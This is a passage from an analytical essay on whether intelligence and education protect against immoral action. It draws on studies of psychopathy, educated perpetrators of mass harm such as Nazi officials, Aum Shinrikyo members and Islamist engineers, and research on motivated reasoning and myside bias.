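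Intelligence could be related in opposite directions to different parts of agreeableness, producing a near-zero overall result, as may have happened with Factor 1 of psychopathy. More intelligent people might be slightly more compassionate but less deferential. The result for the emotional side of psychopathy is consistent with greater compassion, and the surveys in which more intelligent people gave less weight to obedience are consistent with less deference. However, people in Britain with higher intelligence scores also gave weaker support to care, so the evidence on compassion is inconsistent.

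### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Studying psychopaths can help separate moral competence (understanding what is wrong) from moral motivation (caring about it). Better understanding might change their behaviour if they hurt people because they don't understand that it is wrong, but probably not if they already understand and don't care.

In a 2010 study titled *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser presented sacrificial dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. Like the other two groups, the psychopaths considered it less acceptable to sacrifice someone through physical contact, such as by pushing them, than impersonally, such as by flipping a switch.

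The study's title claims more than this result can support. Few psychopaths took part, so the study could have missed a large difference. With 15 people in one group and 35 in another, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. People also disagree about the right answers to these dilemmas, so giving the usual answers isn't the same as knowing right from wrong. A psychopath might also have learned what other people say without understanding why they say it.

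The finding also hasn't replicated consistently. In 2012, Koenigs and colleagues gave similar dilemmas to prisoners and found that psychopaths accepted impersonal harms more often than other prisoners did. Only the psychopaths with low anxiety were more willing to accept personal harms that would save more people. Each group of psychopaths had just 12 people, so this study is not strong evidence either.

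A better test is whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with permission. Some earlier research suggested that psychopaths fail to make this distinction, but the psychopaths studied tended to rate both kinds of act as seriously wrong, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed.

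Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl addressed this problem in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners by telling them how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so that calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well prisoners told the two kinds of act apart, although scores on some parts of psychopathy did. IQ helped explain performance, as we would expect if intelligence contributes to moral competence. But the task measured only whether prisoners could recognise a moral wrong, not whether they would mind committing one.

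## Educated and intelligent perpetrators of mass harm

The prisoners in studies of psychopathy had mostly committed ordinary crimes. Organising mass murder, by contrast, usually takes an institution with staff, money and plans, and the people who run such institutions are often clever and well educated. Historians have documented several groups of these people in detail.

### The Nuremberg defendants

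From November 1945, an Allied tribunal at Nuremberg tried 21 leading Nazis in person. Scientific American's *Listening to Stories from Nazis* describes how the American psychiatrist Douglas Kelley assessed the prisoners' mental health. According to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*, the psychologist Gustave Gilbert was his assistant and translator.

The prisoners took a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, a widely used American intelligence test. Their average IQ was 128, a score that about 2.2% of the population reached, according to The Vintage News (2016). In History Room's list (2021), the highest score was 143, for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the German central bank. The lowest was 106, for Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, scored 138, and Famous Trials gives the same score for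 Admiral Karl Dönitz.

Sorting the scores by the tribunal's verdicts gives a slight pattern:

| Verdict | Men | Average IQ | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 11 | 126 | 106 (Streicher), 141 (Seyss-Inquart) |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120 (Hess), 138 (Dönitz) |
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130 (Fritzsche), 143 (Schacht) |

The 10-point gap between acquitted and convicted defendants is weak evidence that the more intelligent Nazis were less guilty. Only three were acquitted, so the gap could easily be chance, and more intelligent defendants may also have defended themselves better in court.

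The individual scores are not very precise. The test's norms came from Americans, so a German's score depended partly on how well the test had been adapted. The Wechsler-Bellevue also compares people with others their own age, so Schacht, who was 68, needed fewer correct answers than a man of 30 for the same IQ. Errors like these could move a score by several points, but they are unlikely to have made a group of average intelligence score this high.

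Gilbert found it harder to accept the results of a test in which the prisoners described what they saw in inkblots. According to The Paris Review, one leading Nazi's results seemed to show that he was sane and exceptionally well adjusted, and Gilbert refused to believe it. His scepticism was reasonable because inkblot tests are much less reliable than intelligence tests, but he also seems to have already made up his mind about the prisoners.

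These 21 men had run ministries, commanded armed forces or governed occupied countries. People who rise that far tend to be intelligent under any government. Nobody gave the same test to Churchill's ministers or Roosevelt's admirals, so we can't tell whether 128 was unusual for men in such positions.

### The Reich Security Main Office and the Wannsee conference

The Reich Security Main Office was the Nazi institution most directly responsible for organising the Holocaust. From September 1939 it combined the Gestapo, the criminal police and the SS security service. Many of its leaders later commanded the mobile units that shot Jews in Eastern Europe. The historian Michael Wildt studied the lives of 221 of the office's leaders for a book translated into English as *An Uncompromising Generation*.

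Arndt (2007) reports in *Knowing No Limits*, a review of Wildt's book, that two-thirds of the leaders had attended university. Most of the graduates had studied law or political science, but 22% had studied humanities subjects such as literature, history or theology. Arndt also writes that 50% received doctorates. He may mean half of the graduates, which would be a third of all the leaders.

The Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *Generation of the Unbound* (2002) reports that the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office came from Germany's ordinary middle-class elite. It rejects, in their case, an early explanation that Nazi crimes were committed by frustrated failures. Most of these leaders had been too young to fight in the First World War. At university they had learned to see society as a biological organism and to believe that Germany had lost the war because alien elements had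 weakened it. They wanted to act on these beliefs, and after 1933 the new regime offered them careers when jobs for graduates were scarce.

They also justified what they did in moral terms. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Main Office, warned that history would not forgive them for being "too objective and too humane". He presented pity as a temptation that a responsible person had to resist. People can reason carefully about their duty and still be horribly wrong about what it is.

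Arndt describes how one of these men, Hans Rössner, kept some of his old habits for decades. Rössner wrote a dissertation attacking Jewish influence on the circle around the poet Stefan George, and later oversaw cultural policy at the Main Office. After the war, he became director of publishing at a leading German firm, where one of his authors was the Jewish philosopher Hannah Arendt. He wrote admiringly to Arendt, who never found out about his past, but he tried to persuade her to drop the word "Jewess" from the subtitle of one of her books.

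Rössner's career also shows how much people's conduct depends on their setting. Most of the Main Office's leaders survived the war and led unremarkable lives in West Germany. They were as intelligent as before, and Wildt doubts that they had become democrats. In his view, the difference was that no institution now gave them the power to act on their beliefs.

On 20 January 1942, Heydrich met 14 other officials at a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. *The Participants*, by Jasch and Kreutzmüller, reports that ten of the 15 had been to university, eight had doctorates and eight had studied law. Jasch and Kreutzmüller caution that doctorates in law or philosophy were much easier to get in the 1920s than they are today, and that law was a common background for senior civil servants, as it still is.

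The five men who had not been to university included Heydrich, the Gestapo chief Heinrich Müller and Adolf Eichmann, who wrote the minutes. By Eichmann's account, these three stayed behind to go over the minutes. So the men with the most direct control over the deportations were among the least educated people at the meeting.

### The scientists of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world would soon end and that only his followers would survive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* describes the movement's recruits as bright students and graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life.

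Two of the best-known members had given up promising careers. Crime Library's *False Prophet* reports that Masami Tsuchiya left organic chemistry to join, and that Fumihiro Joyu, who had an advanced degree in telecommunications, quit Japan's space agency after two weeks. Of the five men who released the gas, one was a heart surgeon and the others had studied science or engineering.

In *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, Keiji Ueshima considers this almost inevitable, because people who reason well are more likely to notice what reason can't do, just as doctors know the limits of medicine. In Ueshima's account, the young scientists realised that more knowledge would not make life easier, so they looked for a simpler path. This may describe how some of them felt, but it doesn't explain why they in particular joined. Nearly all able scientists know that physics won't tell them how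 to live, and very few have joined a doomsday cult.

The journalist Shoko Egawa puts more weight on the cult's methods of mind control. The term is vague, but the members' crimes do suggest they had stopped thinking for themselves. In 1989, they murdered a lawyer who had criticised the cult, along with his family, and one of the killers dropped an Aum badge at the scene. Egawa says in The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003) that followers acted rashly because they were carrying out Asahara's orders. Their crimes were so obvious that people doubted Aum could have committed them, which delayed the investigation. The killers' intelligence doesn't seem to have led them to question the order or even to carry it out competently.

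Aum also had many scientists for a simpler reason, which is that Asahara recruited them more actively than other people, according to Apologetics Index. That would have brought in more scientists whether or not they were unusually susceptible to his teaching. Most of Aum's thousands of other members were not scientists and had no part in the violence.

### Engineers among violent Islamists

For these three groups, we know how educated the perpetrators were but not how educated a suitable comparison group was. *Engineers of jihad*, by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog, does make such comparisons and reports that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals have an engineering background.

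Their original sample contained 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found information about education for 284, of whom 196 (69%) had been in higher education. Only about 12% of young people in the Arab world enrolled in higher education in the 1980s. Biographers may know more about educated members, which would make the 69% too high, but the share would still be 49% if none of the members with missing information had been in higher education.

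They knew the subject of study for 178 of the 196, and 78 of these (44%) were engineers. If the members had been typical of male students in their countries, about 18% would have been. The odds of being an engineer were therefore about 3.5 times higher than expected:

(0.44 / 0.56) ÷ (0.18 / 0.82) ≈ 3.6, or 3.5 with unrounded figures.

The proportion was very different in some other groups:

| Members with a known subject of study | Engineers |
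|---|---|
| Violent Islamists in the Muslim world | 78 of 178 (44%) |
| Violent Islamists in the West | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Violent Saudi Islamists | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Far-right extremists in Germany and Austria | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 10 of 93 (11%) |

Left-wing groups such as the Italian Red Brigades had many graduates but almost no engineers. Their members had more often studied law or the humanities.

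Gambetta and Hertog reject the explanation that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs, because most attacks used simple technology, a few specialists usually made the bombs, and many engineers in Hamas had management jobs. They also doubt that engineers merely recruited their friends, since engineers were common in several networks that formed independently.

They propose two causes that work together. The first is a mindset that dislikes ambiguity and favours a strict social order. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of male engineers were both religious and conservative, a higher share than in any other field. But American professors are very different from Egyptian militants. In a later survey of 16 mostly Western countries, people in engineering jobs were no more religious than other graduates, and hardly more right-wing. The share who were both was 13.9%, fairly close to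 the expected 9.4%.

The second cause is disappointment. Engineering is prestigious and hard to get into in much of the Middle East, but from the 1970s many ambitious graduates couldn't find the jobs they had expected. Saudi Arabia supports this explanation because it had plenty of work for engineers, and few of the violent Saudi Islamists in the sample were engineers. The sample is small, but if 44% of violent Saudi Islamists with a known field of study were engineers, the chance of finding two or fewer among 20 would be about 1 in 800.

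A critical review of *Engineers of Jihad* in *Reading Religion* objects that the book avoids the relation between jihad and Islam. The objection is fair if the question is why these people became Islamists and not something else. It matters less for the comparison between engineers and doctors, because both groups grew up with the same religion.

Medicine and science are about as selective as engineering in these countries, so if ability made people more likely to join violent groups, doctors and scientists should have been over-represented too. They made up 23 of the 178, or 13%. In Egypt and Jordan, the two countries with suitable figures, about 10% of male students were studying these subjects, so their share was close to what we would expect by chance, although they were well represented in peaceful Islamist movements. Something about engineers other than their intelligence seems to explain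 the difference.

Violent Islamists did not always have more education than the people around them. Of 265 in Western countries, only 33 (12.5%) were known to have attended university, even though enrolment was much higher there than in the Arab world. Educated people were therefore overrepresented among violent Islamists in the Arab world but apparently underrepresented in the West.

### Aims held for years and carefully defended

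The American mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, had no organisation or leader to obey. He entered Harvard at 16 and taught at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, he sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. He also wrote a 35,000-word essay arguing that industrial society was destroying human freedom. A court-appointed psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he rejected. Illness may therefore have influenced his aims, but he was still able to plan carefully for 17 years and set out his reasons.

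Like the Nuremberg defendants and Wildt's graduates, he is a clear counterexample to the strong claim that anyone intelligent enough will sooner or later see that murdering innocent people is wrong and stop wanting to do it. A few such cases are enough to refute that claim. These people did not act on impulse, and they had years to reconsider. They could follow complicated arguments, and some of them used that ability to justify what they were doing.

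One could object that the values of the Main Office's leaders were not the problem. Perhaps they wanted what most people want, such as safety for their families and country, and were wrong about who threatened it. They did hold many false beliefs, some of which they had learned at university. If false beliefs were the only problem, better information could have changed their aims.

False beliefs probably explain some of this, but they don't explain enough, and biographies can't neatly separate the two causes. Even if Jewish politicians had caused Germany's defeat in 1918, that would not have been a reason to shoot children in Ukraine in 1941. And if these men's beliefs were honest mistakes, their intelligence should have helped them correct those beliefs, yet many kept them until the regime collapsed or longer.

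### What the shares of graduates leave out

It is a much bigger step from these cases to the claim that intelligence or education makes atrocities more likely, or even that it has no effect. To see why, suppose that a government has 3,000 senior officials, and that 300 of them organise a mass murder. Of those 300, 200 have degrees, which is the same two-thirds that Wildt found. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an official with a degree is an organiser is

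P(organiser | degree) = P(degree | organiser) × P(organiser) / P(degree).

If two-thirds of the other officials have degrees too, this comes to 0.67 × 0.10 / 0.67 = 10%. The probability was already 10% before we knew anything about the official's education, so the degree has told us nothing. The answer changes if the other 2,700 officials are less or more educated:

| Other officials with degrees | Organisers among officials with degrees | Organisers among officials without |
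|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 7% |
| 67% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 16% |

Every row has the same 300 organisers, two-thirds of whom have degrees. Yet a degree goes with almost twice the risk in the first row and about half the risk in the last. Knowing how many perpetrators were educated therefore doesn't show whether education goes with higher or lower risk unless we also know how many of their colleagues were educated.

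Comparing the organisers with the whole population mainly shows that governments give senior jobs to graduates. Two-thirds of the organisers had been to university, compared with only a few per cent of Germans at the time, but the officials who ran the railways or the tax system were also far more educated than the average German. The organisers' jobs gave them the opportunity to do mass harm, just as some jobs give people the opportunity to embezzle.

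A better comparison for the Main Office would be officials of the same age and rank in, say, the ministry of agriculture. The German civil service traditionally required legal training for its higher posts, so quite possibly more than two-thirds of those officials had degrees. In that case, the last row of the table would be closest to the truth.

The men at Wannsee are slight evidence of this. Nine of them represented ministries, the party or the occupation authorities, and eight of them had been to university. Of the six from the SS and police, only two had. Education seems to have depended on the kind of post a man held rather than on how close he was to the killing. But six men is a very small sample, and the two university-educated SS officers, Rudolf Lange and Eberhard Schöngarth, had both commanded units that carried out mass shootings.

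Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a chemist who joins a death cult is surprising and so gets more press than a killer who left school at 14. *Ordinary Men*, by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a German police battalion of mostly working-class men from Hamburg who shot tens of thousands of Jews in Poland. Studying only this battalion, or only the highly educated planners in Berlin, would give a misleading picture of how educated the perpetrators of the Holocaust were.

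### Einstein, Lenard and Stark

People who hope that great intelligence brings moral insight sometimes point to scientists who rejected Nazism, such as Albert Einstein. He opposed the Nazis publicly, resigned from the Prussian Academy of Sciences in 1933, and never returned to Germany.

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were German physicists who won the Nobel Prize, Lenard in 1905 and Stark in 1919. In 1924, when Hitler was in prison after his failed coup, they published an article praising him, so they can't have been trying to please those in power. They later campaigned for a "German physics" free of what they considered Jewish influence, which meant rejecting Einstein's theory of relativity. In 1937, an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg as a "white Jew" for teaching modern physics, and Stark supported the attack.

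Einstein was Jewish, and the Nazis had singled him out for years. He did not need exceptional intelligence to see that they were dangerous, and many Jewish shopkeepers saw it too. Leading scientists whom the Nazis did not persecute are a fairer test. Max von Laue, who won the Nobel Prize in 1914, publicly defended Einstein's work and helped keep Stark out of the Prussian Academy. Max Planck disliked much of what the regime did, but stayed in his posts and tried to compromise with it. Heisenberg also stayed, and worked on Germany's wartime uranium project.

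Lenard and Stark, like those three, were among the best physicists of their time, and the five reacted to Nazism in very different ways. Like Armstrong's list of humanitarian and vindictive scientists, these cases are evidence only against a very strong relation between intelligence and morality.

### Rescuers and resisters

The sociologist Nechama Tec studied Polish Christians who hid Jews during the Holocaust. In *When Light Pierced the Darkness* (1986), she found that neither education nor social class reliably predicted who became a rescuer. If education protected people against taking part in atrocities, we might expect rescuers to be more educated than other people.

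Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 rescuers from several countries for *The Altruistic Personality* (1988) and compared them with 126 people who had not rescued anyone. They emphasised upbringing and a sense of responsibility for people outside one's own group. One weakness is that the interviews took place decades after the rescues, by which time rescuers may have learned to describe themselves as others saw them.

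Opportunity matters here too. When Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' interviews, they found that people were much more likely to help if someone asked them to. A doctor with a large house and many Jewish patients was probably more likely to be asked than a farm labourer with one room. So even if rescuers had turned out to be more educated than other people, that would not necessarily have meant they were more willing to help.

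Education didn't prevent people from supporting the Nazi regime. According to the historian Michael Kater, about 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far higher share than among adults in general. Some joined for the sake of their careers. That is less of an excuse for students, because Nazis took over the leadership of the national student union in 1931, two years before Hitler came to power.

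Germans with different levels of education also resisted the Nazi regime. The White Rose, a group that distributed leaflets against the regime in 1942 and 1943, consisted mainly of students at the University of Munich and one of their professors. Georg Elser, who planted a bomb that exploded in a Munich beer hall in November 1939, 13 minutes after Hitler left, was a carpenter. To find out whether education made Germans more likely to resist, historians would also have to count the students and carpenters who did nothing.

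## Whether intelligent people defend their existing views more skilfully

Some educated perpetrators of mass murder defended their aims with elaborate arguments, and their intelligence may have helped them do so. Psychologists have studied whether intelligence also helps people defend their views in ordinary political disagreements. They call it motivated reasoning when people steer their reasoning towards a conclusion they already favour. If intelligence mainly makes people better at this, it could make their moral mistakes harder to correct.

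Three claims are easy to confuse here. Intelligence might not stop people favouring their own side, it might make them favour it more, or it might entrench their moral values as well as their factual beliefs. Evidence that intelligent people are as biased as everyone else doesn't show that they are more biased, and evidence about factual beliefs doesn't show what happens to values.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

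The best-known evidence that ability makes people more biased comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. In 2013 they tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They also showed them a table of invented results. Some participants read that it came from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

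| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

Two quick comparisons suggest that the cream works. Among those who used it, far more got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107). But the first comparison ignores the people who went without the cream, and the second ignores how many more people used it. As McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* explains, one has to compare the share who got better in each group:

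- With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 75%
- Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 84%

So people who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed in how many cities crime had risen and in how many it had fallen. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer could be that the cream helped or harmed, or that the ban reduced or increased crime. Each person saw only one of the four versions.

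Overall, 59% of participants answered incorrectly, which is worse than chance. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered the skin cream problem correctly, but only 57% answered the gun ban problem correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to see how answers varied with politics. Its coefficients imply roughly the following chances of a correct answer. In these estimates, "liberal" and "conservative" mean one standard deviation to the left or right of the average participant. A numeracy score of three is slightly below average, and a score of seven is in the top tenth.

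| Correct answer | Participant | 3 of 9 on numeracy test | 7 of 9 on numeracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream helped or harmed (average) | Liberal | 31% | 66% |
| | Conservative | 30% | 62% |
| Ban reduced crime | Liberal | 40% | 72% |
| | Conservative | 19% | 20% |
| Ban increased crime | Liberal | 35% | 46% |
| | Conservative | 63% | 86% |

Numeracy helped both sides about equally on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, it mostly helped people whose politics fit the correct answer. Highly numerate conservatives, for instance, were hardly better than less numerate ones at seeing that the ban had reduced crime. Averaged over both versions of the gun problem, people whose politics fit the correct answer were more likely to find it than their opponents, by 25 percentage points at low numeracy and 45 points at high numeracy.

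That 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 36. Few participants were highly numerate. If a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, only about 28 of these people saw each version of the table, about 14 from each political side.

### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people use their skill selectively. Suppose the table shows that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75. At first glance, the ban seems to have failed. A conservative who opposes gun control is happy with this result and stops there. A liberal dislikes it and looks again. If she is good with numbers, she works out the percentages and finds that the ban reduced crime. A less numerate liberal also dislikes the first impression but can't find the mistake.

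This explains why the less numerate partisans in the experiment were less polarised. If people had given the answer their side preferred without looking at the numbers, less numerate participants would have done as well as more numerate ones whenever that answer was correct, but they did much worse. However, the researchers inferred the process from the pattern of answers and didn't observe anyone stopping early or checking again.

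They think such reasoning can make sense for the individual. One person's opinion about handguns has almost no effect on the law, but that person could lose friends over the wrong opinion. They expect the bias only when a person's position on a factual claim signals membership in a group. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, so a numerate person has no comparable reason to misread data about antibiotics.

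### Numeracy, intelligence and willingness to reflect

Numeracy is not the same as intelligence, since someone with an excellent vocabulary and a good eye for patterns may be bad with percentages. Kahan and colleagues' test also included the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test, so it partly measured willingness to stop and think. A high scorer might be more able, more careful or both.

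In the proposed explanation, ability determines whether people can find the right answer once they look for it, and willingness to reflect affects whether they look. Intelligence tests mostly measure ability, because people taking them are told to solve a problem and know it has a right answer. In everyday life, nobody tells them when to reconsider an opinion.

People also differ in whether they think they should reconsider their views. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* contrasts people who value following the evidence, like a philosopher, with people who value defending what they already believe, like a lawyer. An intelligent person could take either attitude. Kahan and colleagues accept that some dispositions may reduce motivated reasoning, but suspect that these dispositions are rare and distinct from numeracy and cognitive reflection.

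### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Most other researchers have not found that numeracy makes political bias worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that replicated the finding (in Australia), six that failed to, and three that got mixed results.

They count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) among the mixed results. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked on that replication, describe it more negatively in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, saying it failed to find evidence for the pattern.

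Defenders of the original finding have questioned some of the failed replications. A guest post on Kahan's blog, Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), asked whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that other researchers had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit, and that the effect might appear only in a sample that represents the American public.

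Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the numbers from the original table presented as evidence on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

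Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy didn't make this political bias worse. More numerate people were better at reading the table in both cases. The estimated effect of numeracy on accuracy was 0.111 when the answer suited people's politics and 0.110 when it didn't.

For gun control, the pattern was the opposite of the one in the original experiment. A politically welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy, but by only 2 points among those above it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), so it is only weak evidence that numeracy reduces bias. If the five topics had equal shares, about 470 people saw the gun version, compared with about 550 in the original experiment. Only the tax topic showed something like the original pattern, and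 that wasn't significant either (p = 0.069).

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, also failed to replicate the effect when they classified 1,000 American adults by political identity, but they did find it when they classified participants by what those participants had expected gun control to do. The participants came from an online marketplace for small jobs, where 53% were Democrats and 21% Republicans. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan only after analysing data from 429 of the participants, which makes the result less convincing than that of Stagnaro and colleagues.

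The same study suggests that many wrong answers come from the difficulty of reading the table rather than from politics. Accuracy was 75% higher when Yu and Opfer drew the data as shaded lines instead of printing numbers in a table. Participants averaged about 50% across the two formats, which implies that accuracy rose from about 36% to 64%. The lines helped whether the data supported or contradicted people's political views.

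### Wider gaps in surveys

Surveys provide another kind of evidence that ability makes bias worse. Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues surveyed 1,267 US residents between February and July 2020 and tested their numeracy and vocabulary. They found that political disagreement about COVID-19 was greater among people with higher ability, according to PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*.

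A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean more bias, though. Suppose that among less able people, 40% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats believe some false claim about a virus, and that among more able people, 30% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats do. The gap among the more able is 20 points rather than 10, yet they are better informed on both sides. Intelligent people may also follow the news more closely and so know better what their party's politicians think.

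The gap doesn't widen on every topic. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2022) found that basic scientific knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs across a wide range of scientific issues. Stronger political motivation did not increase polarisation among more sophisticated participants.

Given these results and the failed replications, the claim that ability makes people more biased is poorly supported. It may still be true of particular topics or groups. Most of the experiments also measured numeracy rather than general intelligence.

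### Different expectations, same evidence

Even a successful replication would not prove that people were protecting their political identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* that political identity usually goes along with different factual beliefs. A liberal and a conservative might judge the same study differently because they expected different results, even if neither cares which side it helps.

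This can be perfectly rational. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound and always reach the right conclusion, while the other 20% are worthless and no more accurate than a coin toss. A new study concludes that gun bans increase crime. Anna was 90% sure that they reduce it, and Ben was 90% sure that they increase it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is

P(sound | result) = P(sound) × P(result | sound) / P(result).

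- For Anna: 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 44%
- For Ben: 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 / 0.82 = 88%

Ben trusts the study twice as much as Anna does, although both reasoned correctly and neither is loyal to a party. One of them may have started with a badly mistaken belief, but that is a different fault from distorting the evidence.

The objection applies less directly to the gun table, because participants only had to say what the numbers showed. Anna's opinion of gun control doesn't change whether 84% is more than 75%, but it can sensibly affect whether she checks her answer. If a quick look at the table gives a result she considers very unlikely, she has more reason to suspect that she misread it. If she checks, she is more likely to find the mistake if she is numerate. This would produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found even if nobody was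 defending a group.

One of their own results suggests that expectations matter. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the ban increased crime than when it reduced it. The researchers had not predicted this and suggest that people of all political outlooks may have expected the ban to be ineffective.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs by asking people beforehand what they believed about the topic. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer fitted their prior beliefs. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that they don't explain all of it. But a survey can't capture everything a person believes about a topic, so prior beliefs may also explain some of the remaining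 8.1 points.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids this problem with a different design. Participants first estimated a politically charged figure, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether it came from a truthful source or a false one. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be true, their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one more than the other. Yet they trusted messages more when those messages favoured their party. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, although it doesn't show that intelligent people do more of it.

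Those participants still responded to information, and the study concludes that sufficiently precise information would make motivated reasoners less polarised. People who favour their own side may therefore still be open to persuasion.

### Bias towards one's own side

In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a review of research, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) conclude that the strength of people's "myside bias" has very little relation to their intelligence. Myside bias is their term for evaluating evidence, producing arguments and testing ideas in a way that favours one's existing opinions.

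In one experiment, researchers told people that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% said the United States should ban it. They told a second group that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was equally dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% of this group said Germany should ban it. The difference was as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

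Other methods gave similar results:

- When students listed arguments on a controversial issue, such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs, they gave more arguments for their own position than against it. The imbalance was unrelated to their cognitive ability.
- When people criticised flawed experiments, those with better verbal ability reasoned better about all of them. But they were just as inclined as others to judge an experiment more harshly if they disliked its conclusion.
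- Smokers were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less likely to accept the risks of alcohol. Across 15 such issues, the bias was never smaller in the more able group.

Intelligence does help when people know they should set their opinions aside. In one kind of logic problem, participants must judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises, even if the conclusion is false. From "all things that are smoked are good for the health" and "cigarettes are smoked", it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent people are better at seeing this when they are told to assume the premises are true. In the experiments on myside bias, participants received no such instruction, and the advantage disappeared.

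Most of this research used university students, whose narrow range of intelligence could have hidden a modest relation, though Stanovich and colleagues point out that several of the correlations were exactly zero. A large protective effect therefore seems unlikely. The claim that intelligence doesn't cure the bias is fairly well supported, at least when nothing reminds people to be impartial.

Intelligent people can be more skilful advocates without being more biased. In an early study, more intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less closely related to the number they produced against their own position. Suppose one person gives four arguments for their view and two against, while a more intelligent person gives six for and three against. Both give twice as many for as against, so by that measure they are equally biased. But the more intelligent person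 has more reasons to offer an opponent, and perhaps feels more confident as a result.

Both liberals and conservatives seem prone to politically motivated reasoning. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues rechecked a study by Guay and Johnston (2022), which had found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it than liberals.

### Do moral values become entrenched too?

The gun table concerned a factual question, whether a ban reduces crime. A conservative could accept that it does and still believe that people have a right to carry a gun. So even if numerate people resist unwelcome data, it does not follow that they hold on to their values more firmly.

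Attitudes to immigration are somewhat closer to values. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020) found that people with more of this knowledge were more culturally polarised about immigration. They may have used what they knew to defend their values, but the study did not test the cause, and people who care strongly about immigration may have learned more about it.

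The car experiment comes closest to testing moral judgement. Its participants decided how much danger to strangers was acceptable, and they applied a stricter standard to a foreign car than to one from their own country. Most moral traditions condemn such double standards. More intelligent participants were neither better nor worse at avoiding them, so the experiment doesn't suggest that intelligence makes people more attached to their own group.

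Isen and colleagues found evidence in Minnesota against the idea that intelligence generally makes people hold on to their existing views. Among the young people who went to college, the most intelligent changed their values the most. They may still have used their intelligence to defend their new values afterwards.

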